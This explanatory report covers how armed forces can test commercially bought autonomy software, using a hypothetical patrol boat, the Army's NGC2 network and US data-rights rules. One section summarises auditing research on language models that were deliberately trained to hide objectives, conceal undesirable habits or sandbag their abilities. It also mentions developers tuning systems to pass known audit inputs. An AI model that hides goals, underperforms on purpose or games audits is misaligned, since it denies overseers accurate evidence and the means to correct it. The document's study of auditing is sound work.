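# Testing military autonomy built on proprietary commercial software

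## How armed forces test what they buy, and what commercial autonomy changes

Armed forces use test and evaluation to find out whether equipment does what it should before anyone's life depends on it. Testing collects evidence by running the system, and evaluation uses that evidence to judge whether the system is fit for its purpose. Traditionally, the state ordered the equipment, paid for its development and kept its own staff close by while the contractor built it. Autonomy software steers drones, boats and ground vehicles by perceiving their surroundings, choosing actions and carrying them out without continuous human control. By contrast with traditional equipment, companies often develop this software with their own money, sell it as a finished product, and keep the source code, trained models and development records to themselves.

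Suppose a navy buys an uncrewed patrol boat. One company builds the hull, and another, the vendor, sells the autonomy software that steers the boat. Before the boat sails near other people's ships, someone in the navy has to use tests to decide whether it is safe enough.

### Developmental, operational and acceptance testing

Developmental testing takes place while a system is still being designed and built. Engineers check the system and its components against the requirements and the specification, and report faults to the designers. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), by a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes how responsibility for this testing is divided in the United States. The military services' test centres run the tests, working closely with the programme offices, and an official in the Pentagon's research and engineering branch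 oversees them. Contractors also run their own tests, which managers of large programmes are instructed to combine with the government's wherever they can. The results show whether the design is on track and whether the contractor is meeting the contract, and they are important in deciding whether to start production.

Operational testers check whether the system works for the people who will use it, in the places where they will use it. US law describes a field test "under realistic operational conditions", meant to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users". A boat can meet its whole specification and still fail this test because the specification left out the steep chop at a harbour mouth, or because a tired petty officer misreads the display. Early operational tests help inform the decision to start production. The main tests come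 later and use ordinary sailors and production boats (or near-identical ones) to show whether the system is ready to go to the forces.

Independence matters much more in operational testing, because a programme office has an interest in its own product passing. Each US service therefore has an operational test organisation outside the programme offices. Since about 1983, a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to the Secretary of Defense, has overseen these organisations. The Pentagon's list of programmes under central test oversight included about 270 in 2023.

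Schmidt and Guertin (2025), the last two people to leave that directorship, warn in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* that a "flashy demo or glowing contractor report" can make a system look ready when it is not, and that independent testers have repeatedly found serious flaws that others missed. They name no cases, and they are defending their old office, whose resources the Secretary of Defense had just cut by 80 percent. Their worry is still reasonable, because whoever stages a demonstration chooses the day, the route and the traffic.

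An acceptance test is narrower and more commercial. A product must pass it before the buyer takes delivery or pays. The contract specifies what the test covers, and the buyer and seller carry it out, often with the seller's staff at the controls and the buyer's representatives watching. If the contract requires a patrol boat to hold a course for 48 hours at 15 knots, and the boat does so, the navy must pay. The test does not establish whether the boat is suitable for use in a crowded strait, and the contract may not require anyone to find out.

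A sequence of contractor, developmental, operational and post-delivery tests suits a howitzer better than software that its maker revises every month. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), written mainly for government testers, urges them to let the stages overlap and to keep testing after delivery. It also acknowledges a conflict between speed and quality, because testers have to report quickly enough to inform decisions without reporting things they have not established.

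### The parts of autonomy software

Autonomy and artificial intelligence (AI) mean different things to a tester, though people use the terms interchangeably. The Department of Defense defines autonomy as the ability of a system to achieve goals while operating independently of external control, as when a machine carries out a task that a commander has delegated to it. AI is the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, and it is one means of carrying out the delegated task. Machine learning, in which a program learns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, is one kind of AI. An autonomous boat could run on a large body of hand-written rules without any machine learning.

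The guidebook doesn't define automation, but its exclusions distinguish it from autonomy well enough. It leaves out automatic systems without complex rules and the automation of single tasks on vehicles that a human operates. A bilge pump that starts when the water lifts a float is automatic. An autopilot that holds a heading for a helmsman automates a single task. Software that receives the order "patrol this area until Thursday" and works out the route, speeds and evasive turns is autonomous.

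These distinctions affect what testers measure. They can score an AI component on its own, for instance by the share of vessels it recognises in a set of photographs. But they have to score an autonomous system on the whole mission, such as whether a boat completes its patrol and keeps clear of everyone. A good score on the photographs is only partial evidence that it will.

Engineers commonly divide autonomy software into perception, planning and control. Perception turns raw signals into a picture of the surroundings. On the patrol boat, it has to combine a radar echo and a smudge on a camera image into one object, such as a fishing boat moving north-east at four knots. Planning chooses a response, in this case a turn to starboard, based on the patrol order and the international collision regulations, which set out which vessel must give way. Control converts that turn into rudder and throttle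 commands and corrects for wind and current.

The Pentagon's testers use a four-step version of the same idea, the observe-orient-decide-act loop, which began as a description of military decision-making. The guidebook applies it to an undersea vehicle. The vehicle observes the physical world through its sensors and acts on it through its motors. Orienting (making sense of the sensor data) and deciding happen entirely inside the computer, so testers can run these two steps in a simulated sea many more times than they could take the vehicle to sea.

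In an autonomous boat, a small fault at one step can grow at the next. If a camera sits two degrees out of true, the planning software receives the wrong bearing for a fishing boat and plans a turn to suit that bearing, and the control software then executes the wrong turn exactly as instructed. Faulty assumptions about the hardware cause similar problems. Software written for a nimble hull will start its turns too late on a sluggish one, a real risk when the hull and the software come from different companies. An observer on the quay sees the same near miss in both cases. The Department of Defense lists the software's internal settings and its model of the world among the things that strongly affect performance and are hard to observe during a test.

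Few systems are autonomous all the time. In another of the guidebook's examples, a ground vehicle drives itself on clear roads, but when it detects a construction crew, it pulls over and signals a remote operator to take it through. Testers have to try the vehicle on its own, then with the operator, and then during the handover between the two, including when no operator responds to the signal.

### Why armed forces buy the software ready-made

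In a traditional programme, the government pays for development and observes it. For the largest American purchases, officials must have a proposed test strategy before the project moves on to maturing its technology, well before full-scale engineering begins. Pentagon rules call for developmental testers to start work while the requirements are still being written, though the Department of Defense concedes that their role at that stage has often been minimal. By the time such a system reaches its operational test, government engineers have usually sat through years of design reviews and failed trials and have a fair idea of its weak spots.

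The Defense Science Board notes that the final operational assessment can come years after officials set the requirements, and that adversaries change in the meantime. A company with a finished product offers to skip most of that wait. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt, Guertin et al., 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Replicator drone project went from concept to contract in as little as 110 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under older procedures. The 110-day figure covers the paperwork, not the testing. The paper also points to the appeal of equipment that can be updated by download, citing the US Navy's 2024 update of a warship's combat software at sea.

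Commercial firms lead in 11 of the 14 fields the Pentagon considers critical, including AI, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Pentagon Is Overhauling the Defense Acquisitions Process*. Private investors also cover costs that would otherwise fall on the defence budget. MarineLink's *U.S. Navy Selects Saronic for Sea Testing of MUSV Marketplace Program* (2026) reports that Saronic, an American maker of uncrewed boats, has committed private capital to bring its 180-foot vessel Marauder into full production. A vendor can also sell the same product many times. The shipbuilder HII uses its Odyssey autonomy software on both underwater and surface vehicles and has users in 30 countries, according to a company statement in Marine Technology News' *U.S. Navy Selects HII USV to Advance to At-Sea Testing* (2026).

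US policy has pushed hard in the same direction since early 2025. That March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to favour alternative contracts for software-heavy technology, especially "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. In April a presidential order called for a "first preference for commercial solutions" across defence purchasing (Federal Register, 2025). In November the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, published an acquisition strategy whose guiding principle, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), is "speed to capability". *The Department of War Wants to Transform Its Acquisition System*, by the consultancy Redstone GCI, quotes Hegseth as saying in a speech that day that he wanted commercial products first "even if that means bids do not meet every requirement". That last clause stands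 out for testers because developmental testing checks a system against its requirements.

*Pentagon puts out call for robot boats that launch attack drones* (Peck, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Pentagon asked industry for boats that can launch attack drones and wanted them ready to test within 120 days. In September the US Navy announced that it would buy 30 medium-sized uncrewed vessels, ten each from Saronic, HII and Galliano Marine Services, at an average of $40 million apiece. *Navy to procure 30 robotic ships at an average cost of $40M* (Harper, 2026) describes the earlier tests at sea. The Navy assessed how well the vessels perceived their surroundings, how well they navigated by the collision regulations, and whether they could complete a long mission, and it called the tests successful. These are sensible things to check and closely match the parts of the software. But "successful"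 means little without the hours tested, the number of encounters with other ships and the weather, none of which Harper's account of the announcement includes.

Commercial vendors do test their software. The Defense Science Board found that companies in competitive markets test early, tolerate failure and build diagnostics into their products so that they can monitor them in use. A vendor with boats at sea every day may well have more test data than a government programme would ever have collected. But the vendor holds the data, and the contract determines whether the buyer can see it. Government engineers would once have sat in on development, but now it is finished before the navy gets involved, and the acceptance test may be the first test the navy's people attend.

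### The patrol boat

The split between hull and software in the patrol-boat example is not unusual. HII had at least one of its ROMULUS vessels built at another firm's yard in Louisiana. Fleetzero, a marine technology company, supplies propulsion and autonomy software for a vessel that Thoma-Sea builds and Glosten helps to design, according to Marine Technology News' *Fleetzero, Thoma-Sea, and Glosten Collaborate on Long-Duration USVs* (2026). The South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai and the American defence company Anduril have jointly demonstrated an autonomous vessel for the US Navy, according to The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*.

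In the example, the navy receives three things from the software vendor. One is a compiled program, which a computer can run but which a person cannot read in any useful way. There is a manual, which explains how to operate the software and what it should do. And there is the vendor's summary of its own tests: a document of perhaps forty pages, in which the vendor decided what to put in. The navy does not get the source code, the images from which the perception software learned to recognise boats, or the logs of the trials that went badly. With that much in hand, its testers have to answer questions like these:

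- Will it hit a fishing boat? A steel trawler with a transponder is the easy case. The hard one is a wooden skiff at anchor after dark, with no lights, a faint radar echo and nets in the water.
- In what weather? The vendor may have run most of its trials on calm days off its home port. Fog and low sun degrade cameras, and short steep waves can hide a small boat from radar.
- Does the software fit this hull? The boat will turn and stop differently with full tanks, or after six months of weed on the bottom.
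- What does it do when something breaks? Salt may cover a camera lens, or an enemy may jam the satellite navigation. The boat could stop, head for home or carry on as if nothing had happened, and each of those is dangerous somewhere.
- When does it call for a human, and what does it do if nobody answers?
- What about after an update? The vendor sends a new version in March. Somebody has to work out which of last year's answers still hold, and the vendor's note on the changes may run to a single line: "improved detection of small craft".

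## What testers can see, and what each level of access allows

Testers of the patrol boat's software lack two kinds of information, which people tend to lump together as "the black box". The source code, the training images and the logs of bad trials are all readable, but the vendor keeps them. The trained model inside the perception software consists of millions of numbers set by an automatic training process, and nobody, including the vendor's engineers, can tell from those numbers why the model takes one smudge for a boat and another for a wave. A better contract could get the navy the images and the logs, but not an explanation of how the model tells boats from waves.

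### Withheld or unreadable

The Department of Defense, in its guidebook for testers of autonomous systems, uses "black box" to mean unreadable. It warns that evaluating a learned algorithm directly can be impossible, because the patterns the model relies on come from the training data and not just from the code and design goals. Its example is a vehicle that has to recognise stop signs. The camera software may instead respond to a certain shade of red, so that the vehicle brakes for anything of that colour. A reviewer wouldn't find this mistake in the source code, because the software learned it from the training data.

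According to the same guidance, large, complex programs can be nearly impossible to analyse comprehensively even without machine learning. If the boat's planning software has several hundred thousand lines of hand-written rules, an engineer can explain any one of them and still be unable to predict how they will interact when a ferry and a jet ski arrive at once.

Suppose the vendor agrees to hand over everything: the source code, the trained model, 90,000 labelled training images, five years of trial logs and contact details for its engineers. Within a month or two, the navy's testers know much more, including which harbours the images came from and what the code does when a camera fails. But they still don't know why the perception model misses a skiff at anchor, because the model is a list of perhaps 50 million numbers, none of which stands for "skiff".

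Nearly every boat in the training images was under way, so the vendor's engineers might guess that the model has learned to respond to wakes and missed the anchored skiff because it had none. With full access, the navy's testers can check that guess in an afternoon. They can count the training images of boats at anchor. They can also paint the wakes out of a few hundred pictures and see whether the detections disappear, or paint wakes behind mooring buoys and see whether the model labels the buoys as boats. With only the compiled program, testers might not think to make this check, and it could take them weeks at sea.

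Full disclosure lets testers read the images, the logs and the hand-written code, but it won't explain the learned parts of the software. That doesn't make it pointless for a vendor to hand over a neural network, because testers can do a lot with a model they can't read.

Researchers disagree about how much of a trained model people can explain. For years, the team at the AI company Anthropic that studies the inner workings of trained networks mainly aimed to understand them fully, by breaking them into components and working out how the components interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team had moved towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were doing better, and Anthropic already uses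 them for monitoring, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Smith et al., in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

Research on image models, which are closer to what the patrol boat carries, offers a more hopeful view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. In the last layer of an older image model called InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons (the network's basic units) made sense to a human observer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them did. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, knowing that a certain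 neuron responds to wakes would give a tester an excellent lead, but the tester would still have to count how often the boat misses a skiff in a two-metre swell, because there is no other way to find out.

### From watching the boat to questioning its makers

Testers can have several levels of access between the compiled program alone and full disclosure. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use the usual terms for some of them: black-box access for inputs and outputs, grey-box for a limited view of the internals, and white-box for the full trained model. They add "outside-the-box" access for information about how the developer made the system, including its data, documents and source code. It helps testers to divide access a little more finely, by which tests each level makes possible.

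Testers who can see only the software's outputs can put the boat to sea and watch it. They can also feed recorded or simulated sensor data into the program if the vendor has left them a way to do so. They might anchor a wooden skiff off the harbour after dark, send the patrol boat past it forty times from different directions and measure the closest distance on each run. That would reveal the plainest and most important faults, such as the boat giving a steel trawler 300 metres but passing the skiff at 15. They wouldn't learn which part to repair, however. Casper and colleagues count this among the main drawbacks of black-box access, because engineers in every other field take a system apart and study its components separately.

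Internal logs can help testers work out why the boat behaved as it did. If the software records which objects it has detected and what it plans to do about them, testers can compare that record with the skiff's true position. Perhaps the software detected the skiff at 400 metres, lost it whenever a wave hid it, and treated each reappearance as a new object, so it never tracked the skiff long enough to plan a turn. Testers can also use logs to find good behaviour that had a bad cause. On run 17, the boat stayed well clear of the skiff, but it turns out to have been avoiding a radar echo from a wave. The Department of Defense calls this kind of recording "cognitive instrumentation" and recommends it as one way to deal with black-box components. However, the vendor decides what the software records, and a log that lists only rudder commands adds little to what the testers already saw.

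With a copy of the trained model, testers can take the perception software off the boat and run it on 100,000 pictures overnight. They can also attack it efficiently. A computer with access to the model's internals can calculate how each small change to a picture would shift the model's answer (called the gradient) and go straight to the changes that do the most damage. Someone who sees only the answers has to search by trial and error. An attack on the patrol boat's software might find a pattern of pale stripes along the waterline that makes the software miss a hull. A sea trial would include such a hull only by luck. An enemy who found the pattern would certainly check that it works with real paint in real light, so testers would have to check this too.

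Testers can detect some faults only by examining the training data and methods, because the model and code look normal. Suppose the people who labelled the vendor's images marked moored skiffs as part of the shoreline. A model trained on those labels would learn to ignore moored skiffs. Testers with access to the images and labels would find the error by looking at a few hundred harbour scenes. They could also see which conditions the vendor left out, such as fog or night, and check whether the images used to produce the vendor's high accuracy figure were nearly identical to the training images.

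Source code matters most for situations that trials seldom produce. In trials, for example, somebody always answers when the boat calls for a human, because the operators know that a test is under way. A tester reading the code might find that after 60 seconds without an answer, the boat resumes its last plan at full speed. Access to the development environment, meaning the computers and tools with which the vendor builds and checks the software, also lets testers experiment. They can rebuild the program to confirm that the version on the boat came from the code they read. They can also change a single setting, such as the turning circle of the hull, and rerun the vendor's simulations.

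Testers can also interview the vendor's engineers. An engineer might remember that before a customer demonstration the boat kept swerving to avoid gulls, so somebody raised the size below which the software ignores an object, and nobody lowered it again afterwards. The settings file contains that number, but nothing there marks it as unusual. Interviews are inexpensive and don't require the vendor to hand over any files, so it makes sense to ask for them early. However, they depend on memory and candour, and people tend to be less candid with a company lawyer in the room.

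One kind of access doesn't necessarily include another. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, testers who have the full trained model can't evaluate the data behind it, while access to the data and documents doesn't allow them to run attacks on the model. A vendor may agree to one and refuse the other. It might refuse because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of access in AI auditing, points out, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Casper and colleagues describe one compromise, in which auditors can run any procedure on the model but can't copy it.

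*Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems* (Freeman and Wach, 2023) classifies testing by what testers know about a system instead of by what the vendor has handed over. Its "onion" has four layers of knowledge. In the outermost layer, testers know only the mission. Further in, they know the functional architecture (which part does what), then the software's cognitive functions, and finally the physical implementation of the whole system. When a boat comes from two companies, the navy's knowledge may not follow this order. The navy knows its own mission, and the hull's builder can tell it nearly everything about the steel and the engines, but it lacks the middle layers, where the autonomy software sits.

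Freeman and Wach also use mathematical systems theory to set out precisely what a system's outward behaviour does not reveal. One can describe a system by its inputs and outputs, or by the network of parts inside it. A given network produces one pattern of inputs and outputs, but many different networks, perhaps infinitely many, can produce the same pattern. Two versions of the boat's software may therefore respond identically to every possible input and still differ completely inside. Real trials cover a tiny fraction of those inputs, so when a new version passes the same forty runs as the old one, the navy has learned rather little about what the vendor changed.

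Their own pilot study had a small version of this problem. They used an existing object-recognition program, YOLO, to follow football players in a video and vehicles that two small drones had filmed. They didn't know how its makers had tested it or under what conditions, so they couldn't apply any of that earlier evidence to their own task and had to test the program again. They did not test the study's larger hypothesis, that access to models and data would reduce the number of trials needed.

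### What the Pentagon tells its programmes to obtain

On paper, American operational testers should get much of this. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems, as well as live-fire testing, which examines how well equipment survives attack and how much damage it does. The programme manager, who runs the purchase, must ensure that these testers have access to the training data, its metadata and the AI model's technical specifications. The manager must also work with the developer to provide the test team with the relevant datasets, trained models and associated data rights that it needs to evaluate the model's performance.

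A more ambitious list sets out what testers should try to get into the contract:

- access to the developer's computing environment and configuration management network, which keeps track of every version of the software and its settings;
- the training and validation datasets;
- the models themselves, with their architecture and trained parameters;
- the training methods, in enough detail to evaluate the developer's own performance results;
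- the documents behind the developer's assurances about safety, software, hardware and mission performance;
- software emulations, and the documents that describe how the components connect.

This covers the trained model, the training data and the development environment. It doesn't name source code, internal logs or interviews with engineers, although a tester with access to the configuration management network would normally find the code there. Programme managers "must" ensure access to the data and the models, but testers are only to "work with" the manager to "inform" the contract on the longer list. The manager could consult them and still sign a contract that doesn't follow their advice. The manual binds officials but not vendors, whose obligations depend on their contracts.

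The rules on datasets show why testers need access to the developer's data even just to set a fair test. Developers train the model on one dataset, tune it on another, and share a third with the government so that both sides measure the same thing. The testers keep an independent test dataset to themselves, and it may not share any examples with the other three. Nobody can confirm that without comparing the sets. If the vendor had trained on the same harbour footage that the navy later bought for its test, the software would perform very well on scenes from its own training data. To prevent this, the Department of Defense has the programme manager and the testers jointly appoint a "trusted agent", who helps build and maintain the test datasets.

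The manual has a large gap, because it doesn't apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". The department promises an update when test procedures for them mature. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the boat's perception software learned from labelled pictures. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, from a score that rewards some results and penalises others. A vendor could well have trained the planning software this way. The manual would then cover the part of the boat that recognises the skiff but not the part that decides what to do about it. Even if the manual did apply, its access list would fit badly, because such a planner has no labelled images for the navy to inspect. Testers would want the simulator and the scoring rule. A rule that took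 off points for every minute of delay and hardly any for passing close would largely explain any close passes.

Whether the manual still applies is also harder to establish than it should be. Douglas Schmidt, then the director of operational testing, approved it a few weeks before he left office, and the directorship has since lost most of its resources. The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers, publishes a *Policies and Guides Change Log* with entries that run to April 2026. The log includes the manual's parent instruction, which came out on the same day, and shows no replacement for that instruction. It doesn't list the manual itself as either new or cancelled. The manual most likely remains in force, but it is unclear how many programmes follow it, and there are fewer people to check than there were in 2024.

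### What auditors found with more and less access

Most evidence on whether access matters comes from people who audit language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. When Casper and colleagues published their paper in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading commercial systems worked almost entirely from inputs and outputs, as far as the public knew. Some developers wanted to keep it that way. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google said there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

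Their case against relying on black-box audits draws on existing research, not an experiment. An AI system can receive far too many inputs for anyone to try them all, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows what the auditor will try can also adjust the system's answers in those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The navy should take this seriously if its contract specifies the acceptance runs in advance, because even an honest vendor's engineers naturally work on the runs that decide whether the company gets paid.

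*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum because it yields concrete evidence of how the particular system will behave in practice. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position. Watching the boat is necessary but not enough, and a navy that gave up sea trials in exchange for documents would be worse off. However, one of the paper's supporting points applies poorly to boats. Auditors can put a question to a chatbot ten thousand times for very little money, while every run past the skiff takes a crew, fuel and an evening of suitable weather.

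The best-known experiment is described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams that didn't know the objective to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams received the model and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its replies, and it failed. We would expect this result if access matters, but one team without access is thin evidence. The experiment also can't show whether a buyer should push harder for the model or for the training data, because the successful teams had both.

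A much larger study complicates the picture. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, gave each one of 14 undesirable habits, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent acted as auditor. It could always chat with the model, and in most rounds it also had one extra tool. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with chat alone and 58 percent with the most successful tool. The best tools worked without access to the model's internals, by having another AI model write large batches of varied prompts.

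Tools that read or altered the models' internals did worse than that. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one group of models, which had learned their habits from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour itself. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, lowered the auditor's overall success rate to 22.3 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the auditor, which sometimes neglected a useful tool, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to draw the conclusion from good evidence.

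A navy that wins the right to inspect the trained model but has nobody who knows how to do it may therefore learn less than it would have from another hundred well-chosen trials. But the study bears only on access to the trained model, because the auditor had no training data, source code or development records. Tools for inspecting models are also improving. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that turns a model's internal activity into readable sentences. In tests on a deliberately misaligned model, AI auditors with this tool did better than auditors without it, and they could succeed even without access to the training data.

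An audit can also fail despite wider access. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to identify which of five models were concealing their abilities. It judged one of the five correctly at first, and two after the organisers widened its access. Even that small gain may not be due to the wider access, because the team had also had more time with the models by then.

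None of these experiments involved a vehicle, which limits how far their results apply to the patrol boat. The most effective outside tools in AuditBench worked by getting language models to generate text in unusual ways, and a collision-avoidance program doesn't generate text. The experimenters had also planted the faults and, in most cases, trained the models to hide them. The patrol boat's faults are more likely to be accidents that nobody is hiding, which should make them easier to find. Unlike AuditBench's auditor, though, the navy's testers don't know whether there is anything to find. The benefit of seeing the training data probably applies best to the boat, because checking pictures for missing night scenes doesn't depend on anything specific to language models. A better experiment for the navy's purposes would plant the same faults in several copies of a boat's software and give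 each team of testers a different level of access.

### The Army's command network

In a recent US Army programme, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), testers encountered software whose internals were withheld or unexamined. NGC2 is a network of hardware and software that commanders use to share data and direct their units. It isn't an autonomous system. It is built on Lattice, a software platform from Anduril. In 2025, Anduril and several partners, including the data company Palantir, were trying out a prototype with the 4th Infantry Division.

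On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer, classed the prototype as very high risk in an internal memo, which Reuters reported on a month later. Chiulli wrote that the Army couldn't control what each user saw, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, regardless of clearance. Other companies' applications were running on the platform without an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 awaiting assessment.

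The Army lacked usable logs and hadn't assessed the code. Its testers could have watched soldiers use the network in exercise after exercise without noticing either problem, because software with too few restrictions works smoothly. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot of the programme, and Palantir replied that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Palantir's answer doesn't contradict Chiulli's count, which concerned applications running on the network. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, described the memo as part of a process for ranking and addressing vulnerabilities. These were statements to the press rather than test results, so an outsider can't judge from them how thorough the repairs were.

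The Army was satisfied enough to keep buying. Pomerleau (2026) reported in June, in *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*, that the Army had chosen Anduril to lead the network's common data layer. Lawrence (2026) reported in October, in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, that the network would expand to more units, starting with the Army's I Corps.

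The NGC2 problems were fixable. An engineer can find faulty user permissions, missing logs and flawed code by inspecting the system, and once someone had done so, the Army had a list of problems to work through. If the patrol boat's code resumes full speed when no operator answers, the vendor can correct it just as directly. The anchored skiff is a harder problem because, even if the vendor opened every file, its engineers would still have to collect new images, retrain the model and test the boat again after dark.

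## What the contract entitles the buyer to see

A tester who could read the patrol boat's code would find the fault that sends the boat back to full speed when no operator answers. The navy's contract determines whether anyone from the navy may read that code. A contract can grant a right to use information, require the vendor to deliver it, or let the buyer inspect it on the vendor's premises, and the buyer can get any one of these without the others. Buyers tend to ask for "the data" without distinguishing among them.

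### Rights, delivery and inspection

A data right is the buyer's legal permission to use, copy, change or disclose software and technical data. Delivery means the vendor gives the buyer a copy to keep. Inspection means the vendor keeps the material but lets the buyer's people look at it, either at the vendor's offices or through a login to the vendor's computers.

A contract can give the navy full rights to copy, rewrite and publish source code without requiring the vendor to deliver it, so the navy may never see the code. *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data*, an article by the law firm Burr, reports that contracting officers often mistakenly believed the standard clauses on rights also required delivery. A Pentagon manual of November 2025, which the article explains, describes licence rights as "of little value" until the vendor delivers the data or software.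 *Better Buying Power*, a 2014 brochure by the Pentagon's Data Rights Team, made the same point and added that "mere access" might not protect the government's interests either.

The navy can also hold a copy of data without the right to use it as testing requires. For example, the vendor might send its training images to settle a dispute about one mislabelled harbour, on terms that forbid the navy to share them. The outside laboratory that knows how to check the images then couldn't examine them.

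Inspection alone is still useful. Two navy engineers spending three days at the vendor's offices could well find the fault in the code that handles unanswered calls. But they couldn't run the code in the navy's own simulator, and when the new version arrives in March, they would need another invitation to check whether the fault is still there. The Pentagon's manual on testing AI-enabled systems calls for testers to have "access" to training data. In the November 2025 manual on contractor data, access means looking at files in a repository that the contractor controls, so testers can count on getting a copy only if the contract requires delivery.

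### Who paid for the software

Pentagon contracts follow the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Since 1 February 2026, contracting officers have had to use a rewritten version of its part on data rights, set out in the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*. (A class deviation replaces the published text until the government formally amends it.) The rewrite combines the main clauses on software and technical data into one but keeps the categories of rights. The previous software clause, *252.227-7014 Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), defines those categories in nearly the same words and still governs contracts that already contained it.

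For software that isn't commercial in the legal sense, the buyer's default rights depend mostly on who paid for development.

If the government paid for all of the software's development, it gets unlimited rights. The navy may then use the software for any purpose and show it to anyone, including the vendor's competitors.

If both sides paid, the government gets government-purpose rights. It may use the software freely within the government and may disclose it to outsiders for government work, but not for commercial use. These become unlimited rights after five years, or after another period the parties agree on.

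If the vendor paid for all of the software's development, the government gets restricted rights. The navy may run the program on one computer at a time, keep backup copies and modify it. It may run 100,000 pictures through the program overnight on one machine, but it may spread 5,000 simulated patrols over forty machines only if the contract permits it.

The definition of "private expense" is generous to vendors. It includes development that a company charges to its general overheads, even though a defence contractor recovers part of its overheads through the prices it charges the government. But if a company agrees to write a program for a fixed price and spends more than that, the excess doesn't count as private expense.

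Officials are supposed to work out who paid for each part of the software, dividing it as finely as practicable, down to single routines. One program can therefore contain routines in all three categories. A tester may be free to show an outside expert the code that detects a failed camera but not the code that chooses what to do next. Before award, bidders must list everything they intend to deliver with restrictions. Testers who ask for that list can see early which parts will be hard to inspect, and the contracting officer can challenge an entry that looks wrong.

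The who-paid rule does not apply to some material. The navy gets unlimited rights in manuals that the contract requires the vendor to deliver, and in test data if the contract made the test one of the vendor's tasks. A navy that simply buys the boat is not entitled to the vendor's record of its own night trials. But if the navy's development contract orders forty night runs past an anchored skiff, the navy may use the results as it likes, provided the contract also requires the vendor to deliver them.

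The Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which the government pays small companies to develop new technology, is an exception that favours the seller. Although the government pays for the work, it gets only restricted rights in the software for 20 years. A young autonomy company may have written much of its code under these contracts, so a navy can't assume that public funding entitles it to see the code.

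If the contract includes a deferred ordering clause, the navy can order software or data it didn't originally request, up to three years after it accepts the last item. The clause covers only what the vendor first created under that contract, not code the vendor wrote beforehand.

### Commercial software, special licences and prototypes

"Commercial" has a narrower meaning in these rules than in ordinary speech. Software is commercial if companies or other private users developed it or regularly use it for non-governmental purposes, and the vendor has sold, licensed or offered it to the public or soon will. It can still qualify if it needs a minor modification for the navy. Code that steers ferries is commercial, but code for hunting submarines isn't, even if the vendor paid for all of its development.

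No standard clause sets the navy's rights in commercial software. The navy takes the licence that the vendor usually gives its customers and has to negotiate for anything more. The published rule, DFARS *227.7202-3 Rights in commercial computer software or commercial computer software documentation* (2026), has the same effect as the rewritten one. Contracting officers may not require the vendor to supply technical information that it doesn't customarily give the public, apart from documents on changes that the government paid for. By default, the navy therefore gets the same things as a ferry company, a compiled program and a manual.

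The policy of buying commercial products first therefore favours the software that testers have the weakest claim to see inside. The rule makes an exception for licences that "do not otherwise satisfy user needs", and a tester could argue that a navy needs to know why its boat ignores skiffs. But the navy would still have to negotiate for access, and the vendor could refuse.

The parties can also agree on a special licence for noncommercial software. The licence must list each piece of software and the extra rights, and it can't leave the government with less than restricted rights. The 2026 text advises officials to seek extra rights generally only when they need to disclose the software outside the government, or when they want to buy competitively later and expect to save more than the rights cost. Testing isn't listed as a reason, though a navy that wants to hire an outside laboratory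 could reasonably rely on the first one. A navy that only wants to run the program on forty computers would have to interpret the reasons loosely.

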